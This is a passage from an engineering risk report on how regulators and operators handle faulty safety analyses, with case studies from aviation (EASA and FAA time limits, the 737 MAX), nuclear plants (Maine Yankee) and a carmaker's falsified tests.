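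Ordinary changes in conditions make an operating record less valuable, but not worthless. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has operated through the winter and now faces the summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this example, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter are worth about as much as 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less because it doesn't reduce the remaining doubt about summer.

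When the safety target is strict, a small doubt about new conditions can greatly increase the testing needed. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough for the claim that Zhao and colleagues examine. If its developer is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing there. If the developer is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles in the second city, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. At 80%, beyond a certain point, a longer record without a death in the first city even increases the miles needed in the second, because the safer the first city appears, the more room there is for the second to be worse.

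An operating record can also become misleading as it ages. The 3/n rule assumes a constant failure rate, but metal fatigue makes an aircraft part more likely to crack as its flights accumulate, so its early record is a poor guide to its later risk. Software does not wear out, but an update can introduce a fault that earlier operation could not have revealed. An operator who wants to use the record after a tool proves faulty should first exclude the hours before any relevant change, then the hours in which the danger being assessed could not have appeared.

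## Set a time limit for operating at the estimated risk

Aviation authorities use the estimated risk to set a time limit, because the total danger also depends on how long an aircraft flies at that risk. A week at ten times the usual risk adds little to the danger over an aircraft's whole life, but several years at that level would account for most of it. The higher the estimated risk, the sooner the airline must repair the aircraft or ground it.

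The most explicit published rule is GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), guidance that the European and UK authorities use for large airliners. EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, a page of rules and guidance for aircraft designers and manufacturers, gives both the limits and the reasoning behind them.

### The European risk budget

EASA starts from a target of no more than one catastrophe in 10 million flying hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) caused by the aircraft itself, as opposed to the way people operate it. Three-quarters of that allowance covers the risk in the basic design, and the remaining quarter is a reserve for defects found in service. EASA kept the reserve small because an aircraft that spent a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk would roughly double its average risk. Using up the whole reserve raises the average to only a third above the design risk.

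An airliner typically flies 60,000 hours in its life, and EASA assumes that about ten serious defects will come to light in that time. The allowance for each defect follows:

Lifetime budget: 10⁻⁷ × 60,000 = 6 × 10⁻³

Reserve for defects: 6 × 10⁻³ ÷ 4 = 1.5 × 10⁻³

Allowance for one defect: 1.5 × 10⁻³ ÷ 10 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴

Permitted hours = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ estimated catastrophe rate per hour

The rate in the last line is the extra risk from the defect alone. EASA's table gives the results, with calendar times for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year.

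| Estimated rate per hour | Permitted hours | Calendar time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 | 12 months |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 | 3 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 3 weeks |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 | Return to base |

On its own, the formula would allow an extremely dangerous aircraft to fly briefly. At 10⁻⁴ per hour, it would allow an hour and a half of flight, exposing everyone on board to that risk. EASA therefore ends the table at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 20 times the target, where the formula gives 75 hours. At that rate, the defect is already twice as likely to cause a fatal accident as all other causes combined. Above it, EASA regards grounding as the only option, except for specially authorised flights to return the aircraft without passengers.

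Under a separate limit, the expected probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet may not exceed 0.1 during the repair period. Each aircraft may contribute up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so only fleets of more than about 670 aircraft can exceed this limit.

If engineers estimate the rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for a single aircraft is 300 hours. But when all the aircraft in a fleet of 2,000 fly for an hour, they add 2,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.001, to the expected number of catastrophes. The fleet reaches the cap after 100 hours per aircraft, or about 12 days of normal flying.

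### Using the limits on a real fleet

Before calculating the risk, the manufacturer should look for inspections, crew drills or route limits that would lower it, and then identify the aircraft that remain exposed. It should estimate their risk on "reasonably cautious assumptions" and may not lower the figure by averaging in aircraft known to be sound.

The rate may be averaged over the whole fleet if a defect is known to exist but nobody knows which aircraft have it. Suppose 100 aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 have a weak part that gives them a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. If nobody knows which 100, the average is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and all 1,000 may fly for 200 hours before they reach the fleet cap. If the airlines trace the defect to those 100, those aircraft are over the cut-off and must stop immediately, while the other 900 may fly without a time limit.

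For a fleet, the permitted hours are an average across its aircraft. If airlines repair aircraft at a steady pace, the last one repaired can fly for about twice the time in the table, provided the fleet as a whole stays under its cap.

The reporting deadlines are long compared with some of these limits. A manufacturer has up to 72 hours to report a possible unsafe condition. EASA then expects a follow-up within 30 days, with either a risk assessment showing that the aircraft can fly safely until the repair, or immediate measures to reduce the risk while the manufacturer refines its estimate. An airliner flies about 250 hours in 30 days. At an estimated risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, it would use most of its 300-hour limit before the assessment was due, and the fleet of 2,000 would pass its cap more than two weeks before the due date. A manufacturer therefore needs a rough estimate within days.

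EASA describes the results as a theoretical maximum and a starting point for judgement. It warns manufacturers not to use the method to delay a repair they could make sooner without great expense or disruption. It does not ask anyone to count how many of the ten allowances an aircraft has already used.

It is less clear whether a flaw in an assurance tool would trigger the rule. UK CAA's *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition*, which closely follows the European text, acknowledges that approval rests partly on modelling and analysis, and that later work may prove some of the assumptions wrong. For aircraft systems, the authority assumes an unsafe condition if nobody can show that the aircraft still meets its safety objectives. That is the right burden of proof after a tool fails. But the provision covers components with a reported deficiency, and a faulty calculation may not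 count as a deficiency.

### The FAA's method

For large airliners, the FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM, which it introduced in 2011. The draft of a new edition, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, gives this formula for faults that occur at a constant rate:

Fleet risk = F × U × T × Σ × CP × FIR × EO

F is how often the fault occurs per flight hour, U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, T is the number of days and Σ is the number of aircraft. CP is the chance that the fault leads to an accident, FIR is the share of people exposed to the accident who die, and EO is the number exposed.

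If a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and 200 aircraft each fly eight hours a day for 100 days, engineers should expect 1.6 faults. If one fault in 1,000 causes a crash, and a crash kills half of the 160 people aboard, the fleet risk is 1.6 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 160, or about 0.13 deaths. The FAA also calculates individual risk, the chance per flight hour that a person aboard dies. It multiplies the fault rate per flight hour (F), the chance that a fault causes a crash (CP), and the share of people aboard who die in a crash (FIR). In this example, the individual risk is 5 × 10⁻⁹.

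If an accident would expose fewer than 150 people, the FAA leaves out EO and counts "weighted events", so a crash that kills half of those aboard counts as half an event. For metal fatigue and other wear, engineers replace the first four factors with the number of aircraft likely to develop the defect, multiplied by the chance that nobody notices it in time.

The draft contains these guideline values:

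| Measure | Guideline | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet risk over the fleet's remaining life, if nobody corrects the fault | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events | Decide whether there is a safety issue |
| Individual risk, if nobody corrects the fault | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Decide whether there is a safety issue |
| Fleet risk until the correction is complete | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events | Limit the time for the correction |
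| The same, when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | 1 death, or 0.0067 weighted events | Limit the time for the correction |
| Individual risk until the correction is complete | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Above this, consider urgent action and minimise passenger flights |
| Individual risk until the correction is complete | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | Above this, fly no passengers for any period |

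The American and European methods can give very different time limits. The next table shows the hours each aircraft could fly at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, assuming every crash kills all 150 people aboard.

| Aircraft in the fleet | European limit | FAA fleet guideline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 300 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 500 | 300 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 20 |

The FAA's guideline is stricter than the European limit for fleets of more than about 130 aircraft, because it counts deaths across the whole fleet. In a small fleet, it gives each passenger less protection. The FAA wants unacceptable risks corrected as soon as reasonably practical and treats the guideline as a maximum, so the 4,000 hours are not an entitlement.

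EASA asks for cautious assumptions, whereas the FAA tells its engineers not to inflate an estimate to allow for uncertainty. The FAA argues that exaggerated risks draw limited staff and money away from real ones. That makes sense for an agency ranking hundreds of defects against one another, but less sense after a tool flaw, when the main question is how bad things could be.

The draft describes the American numbers as guidelines that neither limit nor compel action, and leaves the decision to a Corrective Action Review Board of FAA officials. The accompanying policy, the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, allows the agency to issue a directive in some cases before anyone has done the calculation.

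The board can also decide against temporary measures. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes a dispute within the FAA over an engine system on the 737 MAX. One team wanted temporary changes to take-off procedures until a permanent fix was ready. The board, which had the final say, declined because the changes could add to pilots' workload and create new dangers. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the board had not dealt with all the safety concerns.

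The FAA put the draft out for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) by MARPA, a trade group for makers of replacement aircraft parts. The policy statement was still marked as a draft that November. The FAA does not appear to have issued a final version since, so the 2011 edition is probably still in force.

### What the rules would have allowed the Boeing 737 MAX

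The 737 MAX is a hard test for both methods. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA issued a directive on how pilots should respond, and Boeing began work on a software fix. In December, an FAA analysis using TARAM projected about 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the problem. The fleet kept flying under the directive. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

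Fifteen crashes that kill everyone aboard are 750 times the guideline of 0.02 weighted events, so the method clearly identified a safety issue. But the projection covered decades of flying, mostly by aircraft Boeing had not yet built, so it implied a fairly low risk per hour.

If the fleet eventually numbered 4,000 aircraft, each flying 60,000 hours, fifteen crashes would be a rate of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The European formula would then permit about 2,400 hours, or nearly ten months. With 350 aircraft in service and 150 people on each, the FAA's guideline of three deaths would allow nearly four months. The draft's stricter guideline of one death, for preventing a second catastrophe, would allow about five weeks. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first. Counting any risk reduction from the directive would have lengthened all these periods.

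Only the strictest guideline would clearly have forced a decision before the second crash. I think the main problem was the estimate, not the limits. At the estimated rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fleet of 350 aircraft would have about one crash every 15 years. The 737 MAX had its first crash 17 months after entering service, with fewer aircraft flying for most of that time.

Under the draft handbook, engineers are supposed to make this sort of comparison by applying their estimated rate to past flying and checking the result against past accidents. One crash could have been bad luck, but the mismatch was still a good reason to distrust the estimate in December.

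### The decision to wait for data

After the second crash, some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the aircraft because the two accidents looked alike to them. AP (2023), citing an investigation by the inspector general, reported that one engineer's preliminary estimate put the risk of another crash at more than 13 times what the FAA's guidelines allowed. An FAA official said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. The two figures are roughly consistent if the guideline limit is 0.02, since 25% is 12.5 times that.

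For a fleet of 350, a 25% chance in 60 days is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The fleet would have reached the FAA's ordinary guideline in about five days, and the individual risk was high enough for the agency to consider urgent action. The rate was below the European cut-off, so under EASA's table each aircraft could have flown for about 100 hours, or nearly two weeks, but European regulators suspended flights well before then.

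Because detailed flight data was lacking, the engineer never finished the analysis and managers did not review it. According to KTVZ, the FAA said in its defence that it wanted that data before acting, and it issued a notice supporting continued flights while it waited. Press accounts differ on whether senior officials rejected their engineers' advice. AP wrote that they overruled the engineers, while AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* presented the delay as a wait for better data.

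The chance of another crash in the three days before the grounding was a little over 1%, by the engineer's estimate. An agency might reasonably accept that risk while it waits for evidence it expects within days. The FAA's decision to wait would be easier to defend if it had also set a date on which it would ground the fleet unless the data had arrived. Without such a date, each extra day of waiting looks as reasonable as the one before, while the total risk keeps rising.

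The inspector general concluded that the FAA had broadly followed its process but that the process had weaknesses, according to HSToday's summary of the findings. The process left a lot to engineers' judgement, and the FAA had not updated the underlying guidance in over a decade. Its engineers did not all receive the same training, and the agency lacked figures for how pilots react to abnormal situations. The FAA agreed to all seven recommendations, including ones to document how it decides on urgent groundings and to review whether TARAM's guideline values still meet its needs.

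### Comparing an uncertain estimate with a fixed limit

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) had already made 13 recommendations about the method. Its main technical objection was that the FAA compared a single best estimate with the guideline without fully accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate. Many inputs came from sparse data or engineers' judgement, and most had no stated range.

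The review proposed comparing the whole range of plausible results with the guideline. If the whole range is below the guideline, the FAA can accept the risk with some confidence, and if it is all above, the FAA can reject it. If the guideline falls inside the range, the estimate is not enough to decide, and the FAA has to collect more data or give more weight to safety margins and backup systems. A tool flaw will often leave an operator in this position.

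FAA engineers sometimes varied the inputs to see how the result changed, but only one at a time. This can understate the risk when several inputs are wrong together. Suppose the best estimate of the risk is a quarter of the guideline, and the fault rate and the chance of a crash could each be three times as high as assumed. Tripling either one raises the estimate to three-quarters of the guideline, but tripling both raises it to more than twice the guideline.

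The 2025 draft partly addresses the criticism. It recommends varying the inputs when uncertainty is high, when an accident would be severe, or when the result is above two-thirds of the guideline. But it advises engineers to vary only one or two, and not to set every input to its worst value at once, in case this gives managers an unrealistic picture. This advice is sound when the inputs are independent but risky when they come from the same faulty analysis, because they could then all be too low for the same reason.

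The National Academies also found that FAA officials could consider design weaknesses and lessons from past accidents, as well as the calculated risk, when deciding whether an aircraft was unsafe. But the documented process for deciding how urgently to act used only two numbers, the fleet risk over the next 90 days and the time left before the fleet reached its risk guideline. The FAA therefore relied most on the calculation when setting the time limit.

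When the committee did its work, the FAA also had no documented process for independent review of the results, and only one recognised expert on its method. It had no guidance on adding together the risks from several defects in one type of aircraft, which the European budget accounts for roughly by assuming ten defects.

### When the inputs come from the failed analysis

A time limit is only as reliable as the estimated rate used to calculate it. After the Lion Air crash, an important input was the chance that pilots would recognise the fault and respond correctly. The crash had called into question the assumptions Boeing and the FAA made about this during the aircraft's approval. An engineer who took the same figure from the approval documents would have repeated the original mistake in the calculation meant to limit its consequences. The draft handbook tells engineers to take care with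 data from the original approval, mainly because it may not match the situation under study.

The earlier example of a system that is either sound or weak, with a record of 300,000 failure-free hours, shows how much the limit can vary. If every failure is a catastrophe, the European formula turns the engineers' estimates into these limits:

| Belief that the system is weak | Permitted hours, ignoring the record | Permitted hours, using the record |
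| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 290 | 4,200 |
| 20% | 75, at the cut-off | 1,150 |
| 50% | None, ground the aircraft | 310 |

Even with the record, the limits range from about five weeks to 17 months, depending on the starting belief. An operator who has to choose one can use the shortest that a competent engineer would defend.

A faulty tool may also have approved the same weak design for every aircraft. If a fleet has 1,000 aircraft and there is a 5% chance that the design is weak, ignoring the record, the average rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the fleet reaches its cap of 0.1 after 200 hours per aircraft. But the fleet's actual rate will not be this average. There is a 95% chance that almost nothing will happen, and a 5% chance that every aircraft is flying at five times the cut-off rate, in which case about two would crash within the 200 hours unless someone grounded the fleet after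 the first. EASA's guidance permits averaging for a defect that exists somewhere in the fleet, but it does not address doubt about whether the whole fleet is defective.

An operator without a trustworthy estimate of the rate can still use the formula by starting from how long the reanalysis will take and solving for the highest acceptable rate. At three of the five reactors shut down in 1979, the suspension lasted about five months. An airliner flies about 1,250 hours in that time, so to stay in service it would need a rate no higher than 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The engineers can then check whether any evidence that does not depend on the faulty tool supports that figure.

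By the 3/n rule, past operation alone would support the estimated risk only after 25 million hours without a catastrophe, which would take a fleet of 350 airliners about 24 years. A physical test or an independent calculation might support it sooner. If the engineers have neither, they can work out the longest period their evidence supports and finish the most important part of the reanalysis within it. If they can't do that, the operator has to lower the risk or stop operating the system.

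## Choose a restriction that lowers the risk in question

An operator can sometimes lower the risk without halting the system, by running it at lower power, in fewer places or with fewer people exposed. These restrictions usually cost less than a halt, so an operator may be tempted to choose one because it is easy to apply rather than because it lowers the risk.

Any measure short of a halt must reduce the specific risk that the faulty tool was supposed to bound. In 1979 the NRC rejected running the reactors at lower power as a response to the piping error, because that would not have reduced the stress in the pipes. In 1996 it cut the power of Maine Yankee, one of the same five reactors, over a different faulty analysis, and in that case lower power did reduce the risk.

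To check whether a restriction lowers the risk, engineers can write out the feared accident step by step and mark any step the restriction changes. If it changes none, it does not address the problem, even if it makes the system safer in other ways. If it changes one, they need to estimate by how much, using evidence that does not come from the faulty tool.

### The gap in Maine Yankee's analysis

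On 4 December 1995 the NRC received an anonymous allegation that Yankee Atomic Electric Company, which analysed accidents for Maine Yankee, had knowingly produced inadequate analyses to support two increases in the reactor's power. The plant's first licence, in 1972, allowed 2,440 megawatts of heat. The NRC raised the limit to 2,630 in 1978 and to 2,700 in 1989. According to the informant, Yankee Atomic's managers knew that the emergency cooling would fail the NRC's requirements at both higher levels if engineers assessed it with a computer code called RELAP5YA. The informant raised no concern about operation at 2,440 megawatts.

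RELAP5YA calculates what happens when a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water. Its most important result is the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. This temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F. Both applications for more power had relied on an older model from another firm, Combustion Engineering. RELAP5YA was meant to replace that model for small breaks, because the accident at Three Mile Island had raised concern that small breaks might be the most dangerous. The NRC approved the code for Maine Yankee in January 1989, subject to twelve conditions.

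An NRC team spent four days at Yankee Atomic's offices and found that Maine Yankee had not met five of the conditions. The NRC's *Notice of Violation* (1998) describes the most serious problem, a gap between the break sizes that the two models covered. The NRC had authorised RELAP5YA for breaks of up to 0.7 square feet, but the calculation became unstable and stopped at 0.35. The separate model for large breaks went no lower than 0.6, and engineers ran it that low only after the NRC intervened.

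Maine Yankee's engineers assumed that the gap did not matter. In their results, the worst small break was 0.15 square feet, and the peak temperature fell steadily for larger breaks. But the older model the plant had used for about 20 years put the worst small break at about 0.5 square feet, inside the gap. The flaw undercut the claim that the emergency cooling could cope with any break, but it did not show that the cooling would fail.

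### Why lower power helped

An NRC order of 3 January 1996 limited Maine Yankee to 2,440 megawatts until the agency approved a new small-break analysis (Federal Register, 1996). The reactor had been out of service since February 1995 for refuelling and repairs, so the order in effect set the terms for restarting it.

Just after a reactor shuts down, its fuel still gives off about 6 or 7% of the heat it produced at power, or roughly 175 megawatts for a reactor that was running at 2,700 megawatts and 160 for one running at 2,440. Fuel in the reactor running at lower power is also cooler when the accident begins. The same flow of emergency water therefore keeps its cladding at a lower temperature, whatever the size of the break. Restricting power was useful for this reason, even though nobody knew which break in the gap was the worst.

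A cut of about 10% would not have been enough if the cladding had been close to its limit, so the NRC also needed evidence that did not depend on RELAP5YA. For large breaks and other accidents, it cited the approved analyses at 2,700 megawatts that set the reactor's operating limits. For small breaks, it cited an old result from the approved Combustion Engineering model, which gave a peak cladding temperature of 1,348 °F at 2,630 megawatts.

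The NRC's order also lowered the pressure allowed inside the containment building during normal operation, from 3 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure to 2. The informant had alleged that Yankee Atomic left the steam generators, a source of energy, out of its calculation of the pressure in the building after an accident. The calculated peak was 54.8 with a starting pressure of 2, but would have exceeded the building's design pressure of 55 with a starting pressure of 3.

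This restriction directly affected the quantity in doubt. The remaining margin was only 0.2 pounds, but the builders had tested the containment at 63 pounds, and Sandia Laboratories had calculated that it would withstand at least 96.

### Was a 10% cut enough?

In October 1996 Henry Myers, a Maine resident who had written to the NRC repeatedly about the plant, asked what analysis showed that a 10% cut made up for the missing analysis. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chair, replied that its staff had judged the cut necessary to allow for uncertainty in the small-break model, and that the company's later calculations had confirmed a substantial margin. The inspection report she enclosed, NRC (1997), gives the results.

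| Calculation | Power (megawatts) | Peak cladding temperature | Margin to 2,200 °F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small break, fourth fuel load, cited in the order | 2,630 | 1,348 °F | 852 °F |
| The same result, adjusted for later changes | 2,440 | Below 1,760 °F | More than 440 °F |
| Small break, new run of an approved 1977 method | 2,440 | Below 1,620 °F | More than 580 °F |
| Large break | 2,700 | 2,171 °F | 29 °F |

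The NRC was right that there was enough margin, but the figure it had cited was out of date. The reactor was on its fifteenth fuel load, and changes to the plant and the calculation method had used up as much as half of the old margin, even at the lower power. If the old result had been closer to the limit, going back to 2,440 megawatts might not have been enough. An operator who returns to an old limit therefore has to check that the old analysis still describes the system.

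The NRC also checked these calculations late. Maine Yankee submitted its justification on 10 January and started the reactor the next day. The reactor reached its new limit on 22 January, and inspectors began examining the supporting files two days later. Since the reactor had already been idle for eleven months, the NRC could reasonably have finished this check before the restart.

Myers also asked whether the order restricted the plant or relaxed the rules. Jackson answered that it waived nothing. But the plant lacked the small-break analysis that the NRC had required since Three Mile Island, and the order let it run temporarily without one. The justification was that other evidence covered most of the same risk at 2,440 megawatts.

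A power limit chosen for one use of a code may not help with the others. In December, when Maine Yankee told the NRC that it also used RELAP5YA for other purposes, the agency took more time to decide. The company eventually listed 16 uses. It found that six did not apply to the current fuel load, and it assessed the equipment or procedures affected by the other ten. NRC inspectors reviewed four of those assessments in detail.

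The limit needed no new hardware. Staff changed the operating procedures and briefed each crew, so it could take effect within days. But it depended on every operator knowing about it, and on 14 January, with the reactor running, someone noticed that one licensed operator had missed the briefing.

### What the inspector general found

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency itself, reported on the case in May 1996. *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee* (Thompson, 1997) reproduces the report's nine conclusions, which mostly concern the agency's failure to follow up on its own requirements.

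NRC staff normally reviewed a code together with its use at a particular plant, but they reviewed RELAP5YA separately. After setting the twelve conditions, they did not check whether Maine Yankee had met them, and learned of the five failures only in December 1995. In May 1989 the NRC's project manager for the plant had closed the requirement for a plant-specific analysis after a telephone call. The company had told him that its program was operational and that it would use the program for the next fuel load. He did not ask the technical staff to review the decision, and none of the colleagues who received his letter questioned it. The company did not use the code for that fuel load and first applied it to the plant in 1993.

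The agency had no formal system for tracking such commitments. One former project manager told the investigators that he destroyed any notes he took of conversations with plant owners.

The twelve conditions restricted how engineers could use the code, but they failed because the NRC relied on the company to comply and did not check. A power limit is easier to enforce, since inspectors can read the reactor's power in the control room.

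The project manager who had closed the requirement later petitioned the NRC to inspect every user of RELAP codes. Collins (1997), in *Issuance of Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, granted the petition only in part. He explained that firms had built their codes from different releases of RELAP, so a problem in one code did not imply the same problem in another. Only two other plants had used the release on which RELAP5YA was based. One had closed, and the NRC had already inspected the other.

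### How the restriction ended

Maine Yankee submitted a replacement analysis on 25 April 1996, which Siemens had prepared with a different RELAP code. The NRC was still reviewing it on 30 July 1997, and a week later the plant closed permanently without having returned to 2,700 megawatts. The reactor had not run since December 1996, so it operated under the restriction for less than a year.

By then the code was only one of the plant's problems. In the summer of 1996, an NRC assessment led to the discovery of a missing wire. Without it, one of the high-pressure emergency pumps could not have started automatically at any time since December 1991. The power limit allowed for uncertainty in a calculation, but it could not help engineers find equipment that differed from what they had assumed.

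After much further review, Maine Yankee showed that the gap in break sizes had made no difference to safety, because large breaks were the worst case and had set the reactor's operating limits. NRC investigators had considered the main violations wilful, but the NRC concluded that the plant's staff had acted in good faith, though with poor judgement. It still treated the violations as very significant, because the plant had run for a whole fuel load without showing that its emergency cooling could handle the worst break.

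### The reporting rule for emergency-cooling codes

The inspector general also found that Maine Yankee had failed to report changes to RELAP5YA and problems with it, according to the NRC's *Report of the Maine Yankee Lessons Learned Task Group* (1996). The duty to report comes from a standing rule for errors in these analyses, paragraph (a)(3) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46). The owner must estimate how much each error changes the calculated peak cladding temperature, and the next step depends on that estimate.

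| Effect of the error | What the owner must do |
| --- | --- |
| Changes the peak temperature by 50 °F or less | Report it to the NRC at least once a year |
| Changes it by more than 50 °F, alone or together with other errors and changes | Report within 30 days and propose a schedule for reanalysis or other action |
| Corrected result breaks a safety limit, such as 2,200 °F | Report it as an event and propose immediate steps to comply |

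Owners add the absolute values of the effects. If one error raises the peak by 30 °F and another lowers it by 25 °F, the total is 55 °F and the 30-day deadline applies, although the net change is only 5 °F. Errors in opposite directions therefore cannot cancel out the way the loads in PIPESTRESS did.

The 50 °F mark measures the error in the analysis rather than the danger of the reactor. An error of 60 °F would count as significant even if the peak were only 1,348 °F. With Maine Yankee's large-break result of 2,171 °F, an error of 40 °F would fall below the mark but take the peak past the limit, so the owner would have to propose immediate steps. The rule works less well when a code produces no result, as happened with RELAP5YA for breaks above 0.35 square feet, because there is no temperature to correct.

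The rule lets the reactor run at full power during the reanalysis if the corrected temperature stays within the limit. But another paragraph of the regulation allows the NRC to restrict operation if the emergency-cooling analysis does not meet the regulation's requirements. Jackson told Myers that the NRC had used this power in the Maine Yankee order.

The NRC last amended the regulation in 2007. In July 2026, with that version still in force, the agency proposed a voluntary alternative, 50.46a. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, owners who chose it could analyse the largest and least likely pipe breaks with less cautious assumptions. Some could then run their reactors at higher power, up to the level where another type of accident set the limit. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's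 chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final rule before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The change could make errors in small-break codes matter more. At Maine Yankee, the gap proved harmless because strict large-break limits already restricted the reactor's operation. A plant that used the new option to raise its power might have less of this protection.

### Eleven reactors that kept running in 2012

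In February 2012 the NRC asked the owners of 11 reactors to correct an error in a Westinghouse code while the reactors kept running. *Computer error affects 11 nuclear power plants* (Nixon, 2012) reported that the error could make the code understate how hot fuel would get after a loss of cooling water. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, explained that fuel's ability to release heat declines with age faster than engineers had once believed. Two of the reactors were at Beaver Valley, where the PIPESTRESS error had come to light 33 years earlier.

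The owners had until 19 March, about a month, to reply. An NRC spokesman said the error posed no immediate threat and did not affect normal operation. Lochbaum agreed that the problem needed fixing but did not consider it "a clear and present danger".

The NRC could be more lenient than in 1979, when the doubt was whether cooling water would reach the fuel at all. The Westinghouse error meant only that fuel might get hotter than expected while the emergency cooling worked, and engineers can estimate a temperature error and compare it with the margin. If the reanalysis had shown too little margin, the owners in 2012 could also have applied a useful restriction by lowering the power, as Maine Yankee did.

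### Stopping new units but leaving old ones in use

A manufacturer can stop supplying a product without withdrawing the units its customers already have. On 20 December 2023, Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, halted shipments of all its models but told owners they could keep driving. An independent committee had found cheating in certification tests across dozens of models. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own sensor. Japan's transport ministry tested the cars itself and let shipments resume in stages over the following months.

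The falsified tests had undercut the safety claims for both old and new cars. Halting shipments kept the number of doubtful cars from growing, but did not make any car already on the road safer. How much a halt helps therefore depends on how many cars are already in use. Suppose a carmaker has 5 million affected cars on the road and sells 50,000 a month. A three-month halt keeps 150,000 more off the road, about 3% of the total there would have been without it. If the model had been on sale for only a month before the halt, that share would be three-quarters.

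Halting shipments is still a sensible first step when the maker can retest quickly and has no sign of actual harm, because cars still at the factory are easy to hold back. But the maker has to address separately whether existing owners should keep driving, either by first testing the models with the most cars on the road or by recalling the models whose safety is most in doubt.

### Going back to an earlier version

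Airlines used a different kind of restriction on the Airbus A320 family in November 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 had suddenly pitched nose-down in flight, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. On 28 November, it told airlines to act immediately on about 6,000 aircraft, and EASA issued an emergency directive. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, which engineers could install in a few hours, but others needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

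This defect was in the product, not in an assurance tool. Reverting to the earlier software worked because it did not have the newer version's weakness.

After an assurance tool proves faulty, reverting to an earlier version of the system helps only if there is better evidence that the earlier version is safe. If engineers approved both versions with the same faulty tool, the older one may be just as doubtful. The same applies when an AI developer brings back an older model. A long record of use can make the older version the better choice, but only if that record covers the danger in question. The older version may also lack repairs for other faults, so before reinstalling it, engineers should list the repairs they would undo.

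### Restrictions compared

| Restriction | What it reduces | How fast it acts | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower power | Heat that emergency cooling has to remove | Hours, once staff have new procedures | The danger does not depend on power, as with the pipes in 1979, or the cut is too small |
| Stricter starting conditions, such as lower containment pressure | The peak reached in an accident | Hours to days | Operators miss the new limit, or the calculated margin is wrong |
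| Conditions on how engineers use a tool | Errors outside the tool's proven range | From the next analysis | Nobody checks compliance |
| Watching for the hazard | Exposure during the hazard, if a warning comes in time | As fast as the warning | The hazard gives no warning, as with earthquakes |
| Halt to new units | Growth in the number of people exposed | Immediately | Most of the units are already in use |
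| Return to an earlier version | Faults that the newer version introduced | Hours per aircraft for the A320 | The earlier version has the same fault, relies on the same tool or lacks later repairs |
| Deadline for reanalysis, with no limit on use | Nothing until the work leads to a change | Weeks to months | The deadline slips, or the margin proves too small |

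## Weigh the cost and the danger of stopping

If no restriction lowers the risk enough, the operator has to choose between halting the system and running it as before until engineers finish the reanalysis. A halt costs money. It can also lead to deaths, because people who lose a reactor or a railway turn to substitutes that have their own dangers.

### The basic comparison

An operator should stop the system if the harm expected during the time needed to learn more is greater than the cost of stopping for that time. In symbols, stop if:

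r × L × T + V > c × T + F

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| T | Days until the reanalysis gives an answer |
| r | Chance of an accident per day that stopping would remove |
| L | Loss from an accident, including deaths and injuries |
| c | Cost of each day's halt, including harm from substitutes |
| F | One-off cost of shutting down and restarting |
| V | Value of whatever engineers can learn only if the system stops |

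Comparing deaths with money requires putting a price on a death. In 2003, Britain's transport department used about £1.3 million for a death and £147,000 for a serious injury (Evans and Addison, 2009, *Interactions Between Rail and Road Safety in Great Britain*). Stopping the system may also endanger people, so an analyst who dislikes pricing deaths can sometimes compare the deaths expected from stopping with those expected from continuing.

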